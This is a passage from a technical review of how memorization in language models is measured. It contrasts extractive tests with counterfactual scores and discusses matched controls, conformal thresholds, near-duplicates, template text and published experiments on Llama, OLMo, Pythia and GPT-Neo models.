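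Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formal test. They first show what can go wrong without one. When told to repeat a passage, an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B reproduced 70.1% of the Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of later ones. The problem is less obvious with a method that searches for a short, often nonsensical prompt that makes a model produce a chosen quotation. A slightly modified version of this method made Llama 2 13B produce both a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

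In a matched comparison, the researcher selects unseen passages, called controls, in the same way as the training passages. The controls should match the training passages in source, format and length, and the researcher must score both groups with the same model, prompts and decoding method. The score is usually the generation probability $p_s$. The researcher must still decide how high a training passage has to score to count as memorized.

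Cooper and colleagues answer this with a conformal test, which uses only the ranking of the scores. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, the rate at which the test would wrongly flag unseen text. With $N$ controls, the threshold is the $K$th highest control score, where

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N + 1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the fifth-highest control. The reasoning is that an unseen passage of the same kind would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. It would therefore beat the fifth-highest control with a probability of 5/5001, or just under 0.1%. This holds whatever the distribution of scores looks like.

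The guarantee is an average over all the control samples a researcher might have drawn. The threshold's true false-positive rate is above the nominal rate for 44% of possible samples, but no higher than 0.18% for 95% of them. The number of controls also limits how strict the test can be, since 5,000 controls can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/5001.

To estimate how much of a collection a model has memorized, the researcher subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold:

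$$\text{calibrated rate} = \text{training passages above the threshold} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix. With greedy decoding, the results were:

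| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

For the short suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. The comparison doesn't show which completions were due to predictability, but without the controls, all of them would have been attributed to memorization. The 50-token floor of 0.04% comes from a single completed control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

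The two rows of the table have very different false-positive rates, so they don't show that short suffixes reveal more memorization. Longer suffixes are harder for a model to produce, but producing one is much better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues held both false-positive rates at about 0.1% by using generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding. The probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones, because a model hardly ever assigns even that much probability to 50 tokens of unseen text. At those thresholds, the calibrated rate was 1.06% for the short suffixes and 2.64% for the long ones.

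The results depend heavily on the quality of the controls. A careful search found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and removing them raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. Contaminated controls make the test stricter, which is the safer error. If the controls are less predictable than the training passages, the threshold is too low and the test flags too many passages.

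Template text makes this problem hard to avoid. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has memorized one of the options notices. The natural controls are notices published after the training data ended, but much of their wording also appears in notices in the training data. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates of training text as text the model has seen, so the researcher would have to use other financial news as controls. Because that news is less formulaic, the notice would probably clear the threshold easily. If the later notices were kept as controls, the threshold would rise and the notice would probably fail. Without the later notices, the researcher is testing whether the model memorized the template, but including them tests whether it memorized anything about this particular notice, which is closer to what a counterfactual score measures.

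### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They tested four books from Llama 3.1's training data and paired each with a book the same author published after the training data ended. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. They scored every overlapping 100-token window in both books, using the first half of each window as the prefix. They then removed control passages that quoted older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the highest remaining control score, rounded up to a power of ten.

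For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A probability of $10^{-21}$ over 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 for each correct token. No 50-token passage of the author's new prose had a probability above $10^{-21}$.

By this standard, the model had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). It had memorized almost none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although that was also in the training data. Each threshold depends on one control book and has no false-positive rate, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But with thresholds 100,000 times higher, the figures for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

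Much of this text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ samples to produce with 95% confidence. Drawing them at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. An attacker limited to 100,000 samples per passage could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five token edits.

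Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting text as "extractable memorization" only if it clears a threshold set by unseen text and someone can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Whether text can be produced that easily depends partly on the method. A search that keeps many candidate continuations at each step, and takes about as much computation as 20 samples, also recovered passages that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. These passages made up 1.8% of the book.

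### Completing text after its removal from the training data

Experiments that remove texts and retrain the model also challenge extractive tests. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted the 50-token openings of these documents wherever they occurred in the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which made it an OUT model for all the deleted sequences at once.

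The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any passage that shared a short run of tokens with a target sequence. When the filter matched runs of five tokens, the models still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. None of the models appeared to have composed the text independently.

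Cooper and colleagues cite this paper and *How much do language models memorize?* by Morris and colleagues (2025) as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. If a model completes a famous passage of the US Constitution after researchers delete the exact copies, it has most likely memorized the passage from the near-duplicates that remain. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence about another that researchers have calibrated on matched controls.

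The reply about near-duplicates is right, but Liu and colleagues largely found this themselves. Their conclusion is also narrower than the one Cooper and colleagues attribute to them. They report that the texts a model completes and the texts in its training data overlap heavily. But they object to the common practice of deciding whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared runs of tokens, since no run length works in every case.

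A further experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this objection. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the post word for word. No single copy was close to the original, so a near-duplicate rule with a small tolerance would classify the post as unseen, even though the model had plainly memorized it by combining parts of many copies. The experiment challenges any fixed rule about what counts as seen more than it challenges the use of completion as evidence of memorization.

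The 40% figure matters more than the dispute for the comparison with counterfactual memorization. All of those sequences passed the extractive test and would have passed it even if the training data had contained no exact copies of them.

### Choosing the prefix

Models reproduce more training text when given longer prefixes, and the results are also more stable. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other text comes before the prefix, as it does when a chatbot looks up documents before answering. For 50,000 web texts from the Pile, they calculated the probability of a 32-token suffix after prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, with the prefix alone, with a related document before it, and with an unrelated document before it.

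They counted a suffix as exposed if its probability was above about one in ten million. For Llama 3 8B, the number of texts exposed in at least one of the three conditions rose from 318 with the shortest prefix to 858 with the longest. The sets of exposed texts also overlapped more as the prefix grew. In all three models they tested, texts that scored well above the threshold usually stayed above it whatever text came before them, while those near it often crossed it. Adding a document hid more texts than it exposed, but it exposed some that the prefix alone had missed.

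Satvaty and colleagues based their threshold on how many attempts an attacker could feasibly make, so it does not separate memorized text from predictable text. This matters because a longer prefix can make both easier to complete. The first few words of an options notice might begin many kinds of article, while fifty words identify the template and make much of the rest predictable. Comparisons of rare and template text by extraction should therefore use the same prefix length throughout, including for the controls.

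The prompt's format also affects how much memorization a test finds. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside a chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message and the model's reply, measured memorization fell substantially in every model they tested. With the template, the model was answering a message instead of continuing a document, so a low extraction rate in a chat window is poor evidence that the underlying model has memorized little.

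## Why copies and templates move the two measures in different directions

An extractive test looks only at how a model performs after training on a text. A counterfactual score subtracts how well models perform without that training. Lesci and colleagues put the two on one scale. Let the measure of performance $M$ be whether the model completes the text exactly, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The counterfactual score is then

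$$\text{score} = M_{\text{IN}} - M_{\text{OUT}}$$

and the extraction result is $M_{\text{IN}}$ alone. The two are equal if $M_{\text{OUT}} = 0$, that is, if a model that had not trained on the text would never complete it. On this view, extraction is an estimate of counterfactual memorization that assumes a baseline of zero.

Lesci and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for long, complex strings. Greedy decoding produces one of an enormous number of possible continuations, so a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. For short or simple strings, the result reflects both memorization and how easy the string is to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* found that as many as 90% of the extractable four-token names it tested were statistically common.

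Most extractive tests seem to use suffixes long enough that text the model never saw in training will rarely pass. In the matched comparison by Cooper and colleagues, unseen Wikipedia passages almost never passed with 50-token suffixes.

But length and complexity are properties of the string, while an OUT model's success also depends on the rest of its training data. A software licence is long and fairly complex, and a model that never trained on one particular copy can still complete it after training on thousands of others. The researchers behind *Train Once, Answer All* took 1,000 sequences that OLMo 2 1B could complete, removed every verbatim occurrence from the training data and trained the model again. It still completed more than 60% of them. For these sequences the average $M_{\text{OUT}}$ was above 0.6, a long way from zero. (Many of the sequences were boilerplate, so the baseline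 for other kinds of text may be much lower.)

The two procedures can also disagree when the baseline really is zero, because in practice they measure performance differently. The extractive test requires exact completion, which is a coarser measure than the per-token accuracy or log-probability used in counterfactual scores. If a model predicts 60% of a story's tokens after training on it and 30% otherwise, the story has a counterfactual score of 0.30 but fails the extractive test. The choice of measure also affects counterfactual scores. Lesci and colleagues mostly could not detect the immediate effect of training on a batch in Pythia 410M using per-token accuracy, but they could using log-probability.

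### How often a copy reaches the OUT models

Suppose a collection holds $c$ identical copies of a passage, including the example being scored, and each training subset includes each document independently with probability $r$. An OUT model lacks the example itself, but its subset may contain any of the other $c - 1$ copies. It misses any one of them with probability $1 - r$, and all of them with probability $(1-r)^{c-1}$. The probability that an OUT model has seen another copy is therefore

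$$1 - (1-r)^{c-1}$$

To turn this into a score, assume for now that one copy teaches a model everything it will learn about the passage. Performance is $h$ with a copy and $l$ without. Every IN model then performs at $h$, and the OUT models are a mixture, so the score is

$$(h - l)(1-r)^{c-1}$$

The table takes a passage for which $h - l$ is 0.40.

| Copies in the collection | OUT models with another copy, r = 0.25 | Score | OUT models with another copy, r = 0.5 | Score |
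|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.400 | 0% | 0.400 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.300 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.127 | 94% | 0.025 |
| 11 | 94% | 0.023 | 99.9% | below 0.001 |

The sampling fraction $r$ therefore affects how strongly the score filters out repeated text, and it can change the ranking. A unique article with a score of 0.10 would rank below the five-copy passage at $r = 0.25$ and above it at $r = 0.5$. With the 70% that Feldman and Zhang used for images, two extra copies would cut a score by 91%. In the extreme case, where only one document is removed from the full collection, a single extra copy brings the score to zero. Scores for repeated text are comparable between studies only if the studies used the same fraction.

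Extra copies make a passage more likely to be extracted, even though they lower its counterfactual memorization score. They give the model more chances to learn the passage, and the extractive test makes no deduction for duplicates.

The assumption that one copy is enough suits the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which went over each document 60 times. It is much less safe for a model that makes a single pass. More generally, the counterfactual score is the average gain from one more copy:

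$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(K+1) - f(K)]$$

where $f(k)$ is performance after training on $k$ copies and $K$ is the number of other copies in the subset. Suppose a model needs three copies to complete a passage and fails completely with fewer. A unique passage then scores zero, because its only copy is not enough. A passage with 11 copies gets a gain when exactly two of the other ten are in the subset. At $r = 0.25$ this happens 28% of the time, so the passage scores 0.28.

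In a model trained for a single pass, the first few copies of an example could raise its counterfactual score before further copies lowered it. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fall as the number of near-duplicates grows, but they trained their models for 60 epochs, so their results don't show whether this holds after one pass.

### Did the sampling keep identical articles together?

The derivation fails if identical copies always enter a subset together. This could easily happen, because samplers for large collections often use a hash function, which turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. If the sampler hashes the text of each article, each model trains on either all the identical copies or none, and the passage in the table keeps its full score of 0.40 however many copies there are.

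Zhang and colleagues chose each model's training articles by hashing each article's index, which is its position in the dataset. A different hash function for each model sorted the indices into four buckets, and the model trained on the articles in one bucket. Two identical articles have different indices, so they fall into buckets independently.

They also checked whether their sampler selects articles independently. If it does, the chance that any two articles are both in or both out of a subset is $r^2 + (1-r)^2$, which is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625 for $r = 0.25$. Their sampler's rate was very close to this, as was that of a standard random-selection routine. The check did not test identical articles separately, but the sampling code doesn't use the text, so they should behave like any others. The derivation therefore applies to their scores. A researcher who repeated the study with a text-based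 hash would get much higher scores for exact duplicates and might not realize why.

### Near-copies and shared structure

Counting only exact copies makes $c$ too small. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 public-domain books. They inserted ten versions of a made-up 100-token passage into each book, then tested how well the model's loss distinguished the inserted passages from new ones made in the same way. They scored this from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation).

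The test scored 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.87 when the other versions each differed from the original passage in four tokens. With 32 tokens changed, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. A version with a few changed words was therefore nearly as effective as an exact copy at teaching the model the passage. The low score for a single copy also suggests that one copy may not be enough for a model to learn a passage in a single pass.

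Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile also had a near-copy with no more than four tokens changed. About 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. A big template can have thousands of near-copies, so practically every OUT model will have trained on many of them. Zhang and colleagues traced predictions on unseen articles back to individual training articles. When the articles came from a template, no single training article had much influence, because many similar ones shared that influence.

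Near-copies have a more mixed effect on extraction. They help the model reproduce a template's fixed wording, but the different entries in its slots compete with each other. Prashanth and colleagues counted, for each text, how many others had a similar meaning and nearly the same opening. Among texts with few exact copies and no simple repeating or counting pattern, those with higher counts were extracted no more often, or less often. A likely reason is that the model often continues with the wrong version, as it might with the strike prices in the options notices.

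Text can also be predictable without any close copy, because other texts follow the same rules. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with artificial languages whose grammars generate strings of symbols and use some rules far more often than others. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on data that included a string of high, medium or low frequency, and compared it with a model trained on the same data without any copy of that string.

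The experiment used a fixed loss threshold as a stand-in for extraction. The model's loss fell below it after 6 epochs for the frequent string, 10 for the moderately frequent one and 12 for the rare one. Counterfactual memorization of a string starts when the model's loss on it first falls below that of a model trained without it. The strings reached this point in the reverse order, with the rare one first.

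Exact copies cannot explain the reversal, since the comparison model was trained without any. The frequent string is built from common grammar rules, which the model also learns from other strings. This result is better evidence that frequency need not raise a counterfactual score than that frequency always lowers it, because it concerns when memorization starts, at least one other language gave a different order, and the most and least frequent tenths of the strings ended up with nearly equal counterfactual memorization.

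The two measures diverged more clearly when Ghosh and colleagues enlarged the training set from 16 strings to 1,024. Memorization increased under the fixed threshold but decreased under the counterfactual measure. The counterfactual measure fell because the model learned more of the language from the larger set, which improved its predictions for strings it had not seen.

### Five examples side by side

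The next table gives invented results for a researcher who trained many models on random quarters of a collection and ran an extractive test on a model trained on all of it. The last column gives the counterfactual score when the OUT models have trained on no copy or near-copy of the example.

| Text | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | Score | Extractable? | Score with the whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
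| News story about a unique event, half learned | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.28 | no | 0.28 |
| Unique contact notice, learned exactly | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | yes | 0.65 |
| Notice from a template, tested on its fixed wording | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | yes | 0.47 |
| Distinctive poem with 100 copies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | yes | 0.61 |
| Garbled text, never learned | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | no | 0.01 |

The contact notice is memorized under both definitions, and the garbled text under neither. The garbled text is as rare as the contact notice, so rarity alone does not produce a high counterfactual score. In real data, Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest documents had low scores because even the IN models could not learn them, and that documents of middling difficulty had the highest scores.

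A low score can therefore mean that models predict a text well without training on it, as with the poem, or that they predict it badly even after training on it, as with the garbled text. Published scores should include the IN and OUT averages as well as the difference, because the difference alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The two procedures disagree on the other three texts. The news story has a substantial counterfactual score but is not extractable, because a model that gets 60% of the tokens right will not reproduce 50 in a row. The template notice and the poem are extractable but have scores near zero. An OUT model for one copy of the poem has still trained on about 25 of the other 99 copies, so leaving out that one copy makes no visible difference.

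Removing the whole group gives the poem and the template notice high scores, consistent with their extraction results. The procedures still differ only on the news story, whose score never depended on copies. This difference comes entirely from comparing average accuracy with exact completion, and a researcher could remove it by using exact completion for both.

Removing near-duplicates as a group need not require training more models. The researcher first sorts the collection into groups of near-duplicates, then randomly includes or leaves out each whole group when drawing a training subset. The hard part is deciding how similar two texts must be to belong to the same group, and for template text the scores may depend heavily on that threshold.

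The single-copy and group scores also have different uses. For a person whose address appears on one page, the single-copy score is the relevant one because it measures what the model learned from that page. A songwriter whose lyrics are on hundreds of sites needs the group score, which shows whether the model learned the lyrics from all the copies together.

### Three properties behind one label

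"Repeated text" can mean a passage that has exact copies, has near-copies, or is predictable from general patterns. Any of these can let an OUT model succeed, and researchers can tell them apart by removing more and more of the related text. Liu and colleagues' deletion and retraining experiment comes closest to doing this.

Up to 40% of the completions in that experiment survived the removal of exact copies, and about 1% survived the five-token filter. This suggests that exact copies accounted for at least 60% of the completions, near-copies and shorter overlaps for up to 39%, and predictability for about 1%. These shares are approximate because training runs differ, so some sequences would have failed in a retrained model anyway, and because a five-token filter deletes ordinary phrases along with real near-copies.

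Other evidence supports the last category. Liu and colleagues gave the sequences that remained after filtering to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of the same web collection. These models could also complete a larger share of the remaining sequences as the filter became stricter, as expected if more of those sequences were patterns that any competent model can continue.

An experiment can easily vary two of these properties at once by accident. In the planted-copy experiment in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, the training sets ranged from 180 near-duplicates and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no near-duplicates. The baseline models were trained on the same sets with the exact copies removed and the near-duplicates kept. The paper attributes the rise in the counterfactual score to the falling number of near-duplicates,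 but the number of exact copies removed also rose from 0 to 60. In the set with no exact copies, the baseline had the same training data as the main model, so the true difference between them was zero by construction. A test of near-copying would hold the number of exact copies fixed and vary only the number of near-duplicates.

Counting exact copies doesn't rule out templates or predictable patterns. The same researchers tested 1,000 sequences from a public extraction challenge that each occur exactly once in the Pile. By their metric, around 40% of the extractable ones were statistically common. A study that selects "rare" examples by a copy count of one will include much text that is neither rare nor hard to predict. It needs a near-duplicate search to find the templates, and an OUT model, or at least a model trained on different data, to find the patterns.

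## What each procedure finds in language models

### Texts with high counterfactual scores

The highest-scoring documents in RealNews hardly look like news. Zhang and colleagues show a document written in capital letters (0.65), a page of greyhound racing tips (0.63), a page in English and Arabic (0.58) and a recipe for wonton soup (0.58). Reports of particular events score lower, such as the school story (0.28) and an article on the arrest of the Bahraini activist Nabeel Rajab (0.15). The options notices score near the bottom, at 0.036. The pattern was similar in C4 and Wikipedia. Many low-scoring Wikipedia articles open with the same sentence about an unincorporated community in Virginia, with only the place and county changed.

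Templated pages can score high or low. The racing tips score high even though they follow a template, repeating a time, a dog's name and a few numbers. These details fill nearly the whole page, and other pages would not help a model predict them. In an options notice, only a few words change. The score seems to depend on how much of the page's wording is shared with other pages.

The web domains in C4 show the same contrast. Scores were high for a car dealer's structured sales listings and very low for a site that generates a page for each American zip code from common templates. Chinese-language Wikipedia also scored high, presumably because C4 contains little other Chinese text, so the same articles might well score lower in a Chinese collection. In RealNews, one commentary site that often quotes other news outlets had low scores, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the quoted passages were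 responsible.

A document can have a high score without teaching the models anything useful. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much training on each document improved predictions on unseen documents. This effect dropped markedly for documents with scores above 0.4. They suggest that many of these are low-quality text, which a model can only learn by memorizing and which helps little with predicting other text. Rare but informative text is probably easier to find in the middle of the ranking, where the event reports are.

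Part of the reason that documents of intermediate difficulty have the highest scores is arithmetic. To measure how easy a document is, Zhang and colleagues added its IN accuracy $a$ to its OUT accuracy $b$. The score is $a - b$, and both accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so

$$a - b \le \min(a + b,\; 2 - (a + b))$$

A document with a score of 0.65 must therefore have a sum between 0.65 and 1.35, in the middle of the scale. A text that every model learns perfectly, but that no model can predict without training on it, would also count as intermediate.

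Even the IN models could not learn some badly formatted, foreign-language and garbled documents, so some foreign-language text has low scores, although other examples have some of the highest.

### Duplicates explain only part of the scores

Of the 2.01 million RealNews documents, about 38,000 had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39), but a linear fit on the number of near-duplicates accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores ($0.39^2 \approx 0.15$). The other 98% of documents had no near-duplicate at the chosen cut-off, so differences in their scores must have other causes, such as formatting, language and subject.

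Removing near-duplicates from C4 supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared counterfactual memorization scores on the original collection with scores on a version with about 3% of the documents removed, and found no significant difference in the overall distribution. The highest-scoring documents were mostly unaffected, as one would expect if few of them had near-duplicates. The filter was also fairly conservative, since it kept the alumni placeholder pages.

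Counterfactual memorization does find rare text, but most of the collection is rare by this standard. The rare texts that rank highest are those that are also odd and that the models can learn.

### How extraction rises with repetition

The early extraction papers mostly studied repetition. Lee and colleagues had a model trained on C4 generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, and more than 1% of the tokens belonged to long runs copied from the training data. When they removed duplicates from the data and retrained, the new models produced about a tenth as much copied text. Because they changed the data directly, this is good evidence that repetition causes copying.

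Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models on average generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorized sequences did little better than chance on sequences without duplicates.

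Carlini and colleagues used prompts instead and found a gentler slope. The share of sequences that a model could complete rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. The two results are compatible because an unprompted model must generate the opening as well as the rest, which makes rare text much less likely to appear. A prompted test supplies the opening, and its success rate cannot exceed 100%.

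Carlini and colleagues also tested models trained with and without deduplication. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies, removing exact duplicates cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with sequences repeated more than about a hundred times, perhaps because no deduplication method catches every copy.

The effect of additional copies may also level off. Prashanth and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict which sequences Pythia could complete. For sequences with up to five copies, more copies meant a higher chance of extraction. Above five, the number of copies made hardly any difference. Carlini and colleagues found a steady rise, but the two findings may be compatible because the statistical models also took account of how well Pythia predicted each sequence. Repetition improves those predictions, so the models may have attributed much of its effect to them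 instead of to the copy count.

"Repeated text" describes what the early extraction studies found better than "template text" does, because none of this work shows that extraction favors templates as such. The papers by Kandpal and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues count exact copies of a sequence, and a popular poem has many exact copies without being a template. Prashanth and colleagues came closer to testing templates by counting sequences with similar openings, and found that these did not make extraction more likely.

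### Did anyone run both procedures on the same models?

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from 2021, contrasts the two kinds of memorization only by argument. Raunak and Menezes cited the paper the following year. A later version moves the argument to an appendix and adds the −0.39 correlation, which it compares with the positive correlations that Lee, Carlini, Kandpal and their colleagues had published. Those earlier correlations came from different models, data and measures of performance.

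Zhang and colleagues came closest to a joint test when they analyzed 24,576 texts generated by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on RealNews. They used their own 400 models to estimate how much each training article affected predictions on these texts. The largest effects were about half the size of those on held-out news articles. But the analysis did not test whether Grover could complete articles with high or low scores. The scores also covered only the first two million documents in RealNews, while Grover was trained on the whole dataset.

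*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) compares the two methods directly, using GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a dataset of questions and answers. The researchers selected 1,000 records at random as unique records. They selected another 100 and made five versions of each, all with the same question. One version kept the original answer, and the other four each had one randomly chosen token of the answer replaced with a random token.

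They then trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the resulting 1,500 records. The counterfactual score was the difference in loss between OUT and IN models. For extraction, they gave a model the question and used BLEU to compare its answer with the true one. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
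|---|---|---|
| Mean counterfactual score | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Mean BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates lowered the counterfactual score almost threefold and raised the overlap with the true answer fivefold, consistent with the usual summary. The researchers chose at random which records would get near-duplicates, so the type of text cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that near-duplicates alone can move the two measures in opposite directions in a language model.

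The score fell less than simple arithmetic would suggest. Each OUT model had an even chance of training on each of the other four versions, so only one in sixteen trained on none of them. If a single near-copy taught a model everything, the average score should have dropped from 1.41 to about 0.09, but it was 0.495. One copy may teach only part of an answer. Also, four of the five versions each contain a random token found in no other version, and a model would learn to expect that token only by training on that version. The averages are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

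The experiment is a limited test of rare against template text. A BLEU score of 0.363 is far from a word-for-word match, so it does not show how many answers would pass the usual extractive test. Near-duplicates that share the whole question and all but about one token of the answer are closer to exact copies than to options notices. A change in copy count also does not explain why capital letters or racing tips score high.

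Training on a unique record lowered the loss by 1.41 on average. If the loss is in nats per token, the model gave a typical correct token about four times the probability it had without that training. Even so, the model's answers had almost no overlap with the true ones.

The last row of the table suggests that a researcher who has already trained models for counterfactual scores can also use them to look for near-duplicates, without first choosing a similarity cut-off. A unique record had by far the largest effect on how well the models predicted it, but when a record had near-duplicates, they had almost as much effect as the record itself. The same calculation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, found natural near-duplicates.

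Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found no correlation between extraction and the success of their membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion parameters on subsets of C4. The attack compared the model's loss on the text with the losses of models trained with the text (IN models) and without it (OUT models), so it used much of the same information as a counterfactual score.

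Finding no correlation is a weaker result than the opposite movement in the GPT-Neo experiment, but the two are compatible. The attack tests whether IN and OUT losses are far enough apart to tell which group a model belongs to, which depends on how much the losses vary as well as on their averages. It also worked only moderately well on models trained for a single pass, never reaching 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the signal for individual texts is so weak, noise could easily hide a modest correlation with extraction.

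### Three measures on the same training runs

Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures of memorization and found that the rarest of three strings came last by a fixed loss threshold but first by the counterfactual measure. The third measure, their own contextual memorization, uses a stricter baseline than the counterfactual measure.

They explain the idea with an English speaker and a German speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of the recital is due to memorization. For a language model, the question is how well it could have learned to predict the string from other strings. An OUT model's loss on the string first falls as it learns the language, then rises as it overfits to its own training strings. Counterfactual memorization compares the IN and OUT models at the same point in training. Contextual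 memorization compares the IN model with the lowest loss the OUT model ever reached:

$$\text{contextual score} = \frac{\min L_{\text{OUT}} - L_{\text{IN}}}{\min L_{\text{OUT}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{IN}}$ is the current loss of the model trained on the string, and the score is zero until $L_{\text{IN}}$ falls below the OUT model's minimum loss. Suppose the OUT model's loss falls to a minimum of 0.6 after five epochs and rises to 0.9 after twenty, when the IN model's loss is 0.45. The contextual score is then (0.6 − 0.45)/0.6 = 0.25. The counterfactual score, which Ghosh and colleagues also express as a fraction of the OUT loss, is (0.9 − 0.45)/0.9 = 0.50, twice the contextual score because the OUT model's loss rose after epoch five.

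The RealNews models were overfitting for most of their training, so their final OUT accuracies are lower than they could have been. At least some of the counterfactual scores must therefore be larger than they would be against the best OUT models. The ranking might also be different against those models, if overfitting damages predictions on some kinds of text more than others.

When Ghosh and colleagues compared the most and least frequent tenths of strings, only the fixed threshold showed more memorization among the frequent ones. The contextual and counterfactual measures gave nearly equal results for both groups, though the contextual measure was slightly lower for frequent strings in one comparison. These results show less contrast than the reversal among three strings, and are probably a better guide to the language as a whole.

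Ghosh and colleagues used a baseline with no copies of the string, so their counterfactual measure is closer to a group score and need not fall just because a string has many copies. Their result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the lower scores that Zhang and colleagues found for documents with more near-duplicates.

The measures disagreed most clearly when whole languages were compared. In a low-entropy language, some strings are much more common than others and the patterns are easy to predict, while a high-entropy language has little predictable structure. When the model had learned each language best, a loss threshold of 0.2 counted almost every training string in the low-entropy language as memorized and none in the high-entropy one. By the other two measures, the model had memorized nearly all the strings in the high-entropy language but only a sizeable subset in the low-entropy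 one. This comparison is closer to the difference between template and rare text than the frequency comparison is, because it varies how predictable the text is.

The loss threshold only approximates extraction. A loss of 0.2 nats per token means a typical probability of about 82% for each correct token, but a string with that average loss could still contain a token the model gets wrong.

The artificial languages have another limit, because frequency and predictability rise together in them, while in ordinary text a frequent passage can be hard to predict. Many web pages may quote a poem full of unusual phrases, for example, and a model would have little chance of predicting it without having trained on a copy. Options notices are more like the artificial languages in this respect. Ghosh and colleagues found that the measures also disagreed about when memorization begins in English, German,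 Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text, though this doesn't by itself show the same reversal with frequency.

### The mixture of texts that models can complete

How much of the extractable text is actually repeated? Prashanth and colleagues sorted a full list of the sequences that Pythia models could complete, with 32-token prefixes and suffixes, into recitation (more than five copies), reconstruction (repeating or counting) and recollection (the rest):

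| Pythia model | Extractable sequences | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 411,448 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
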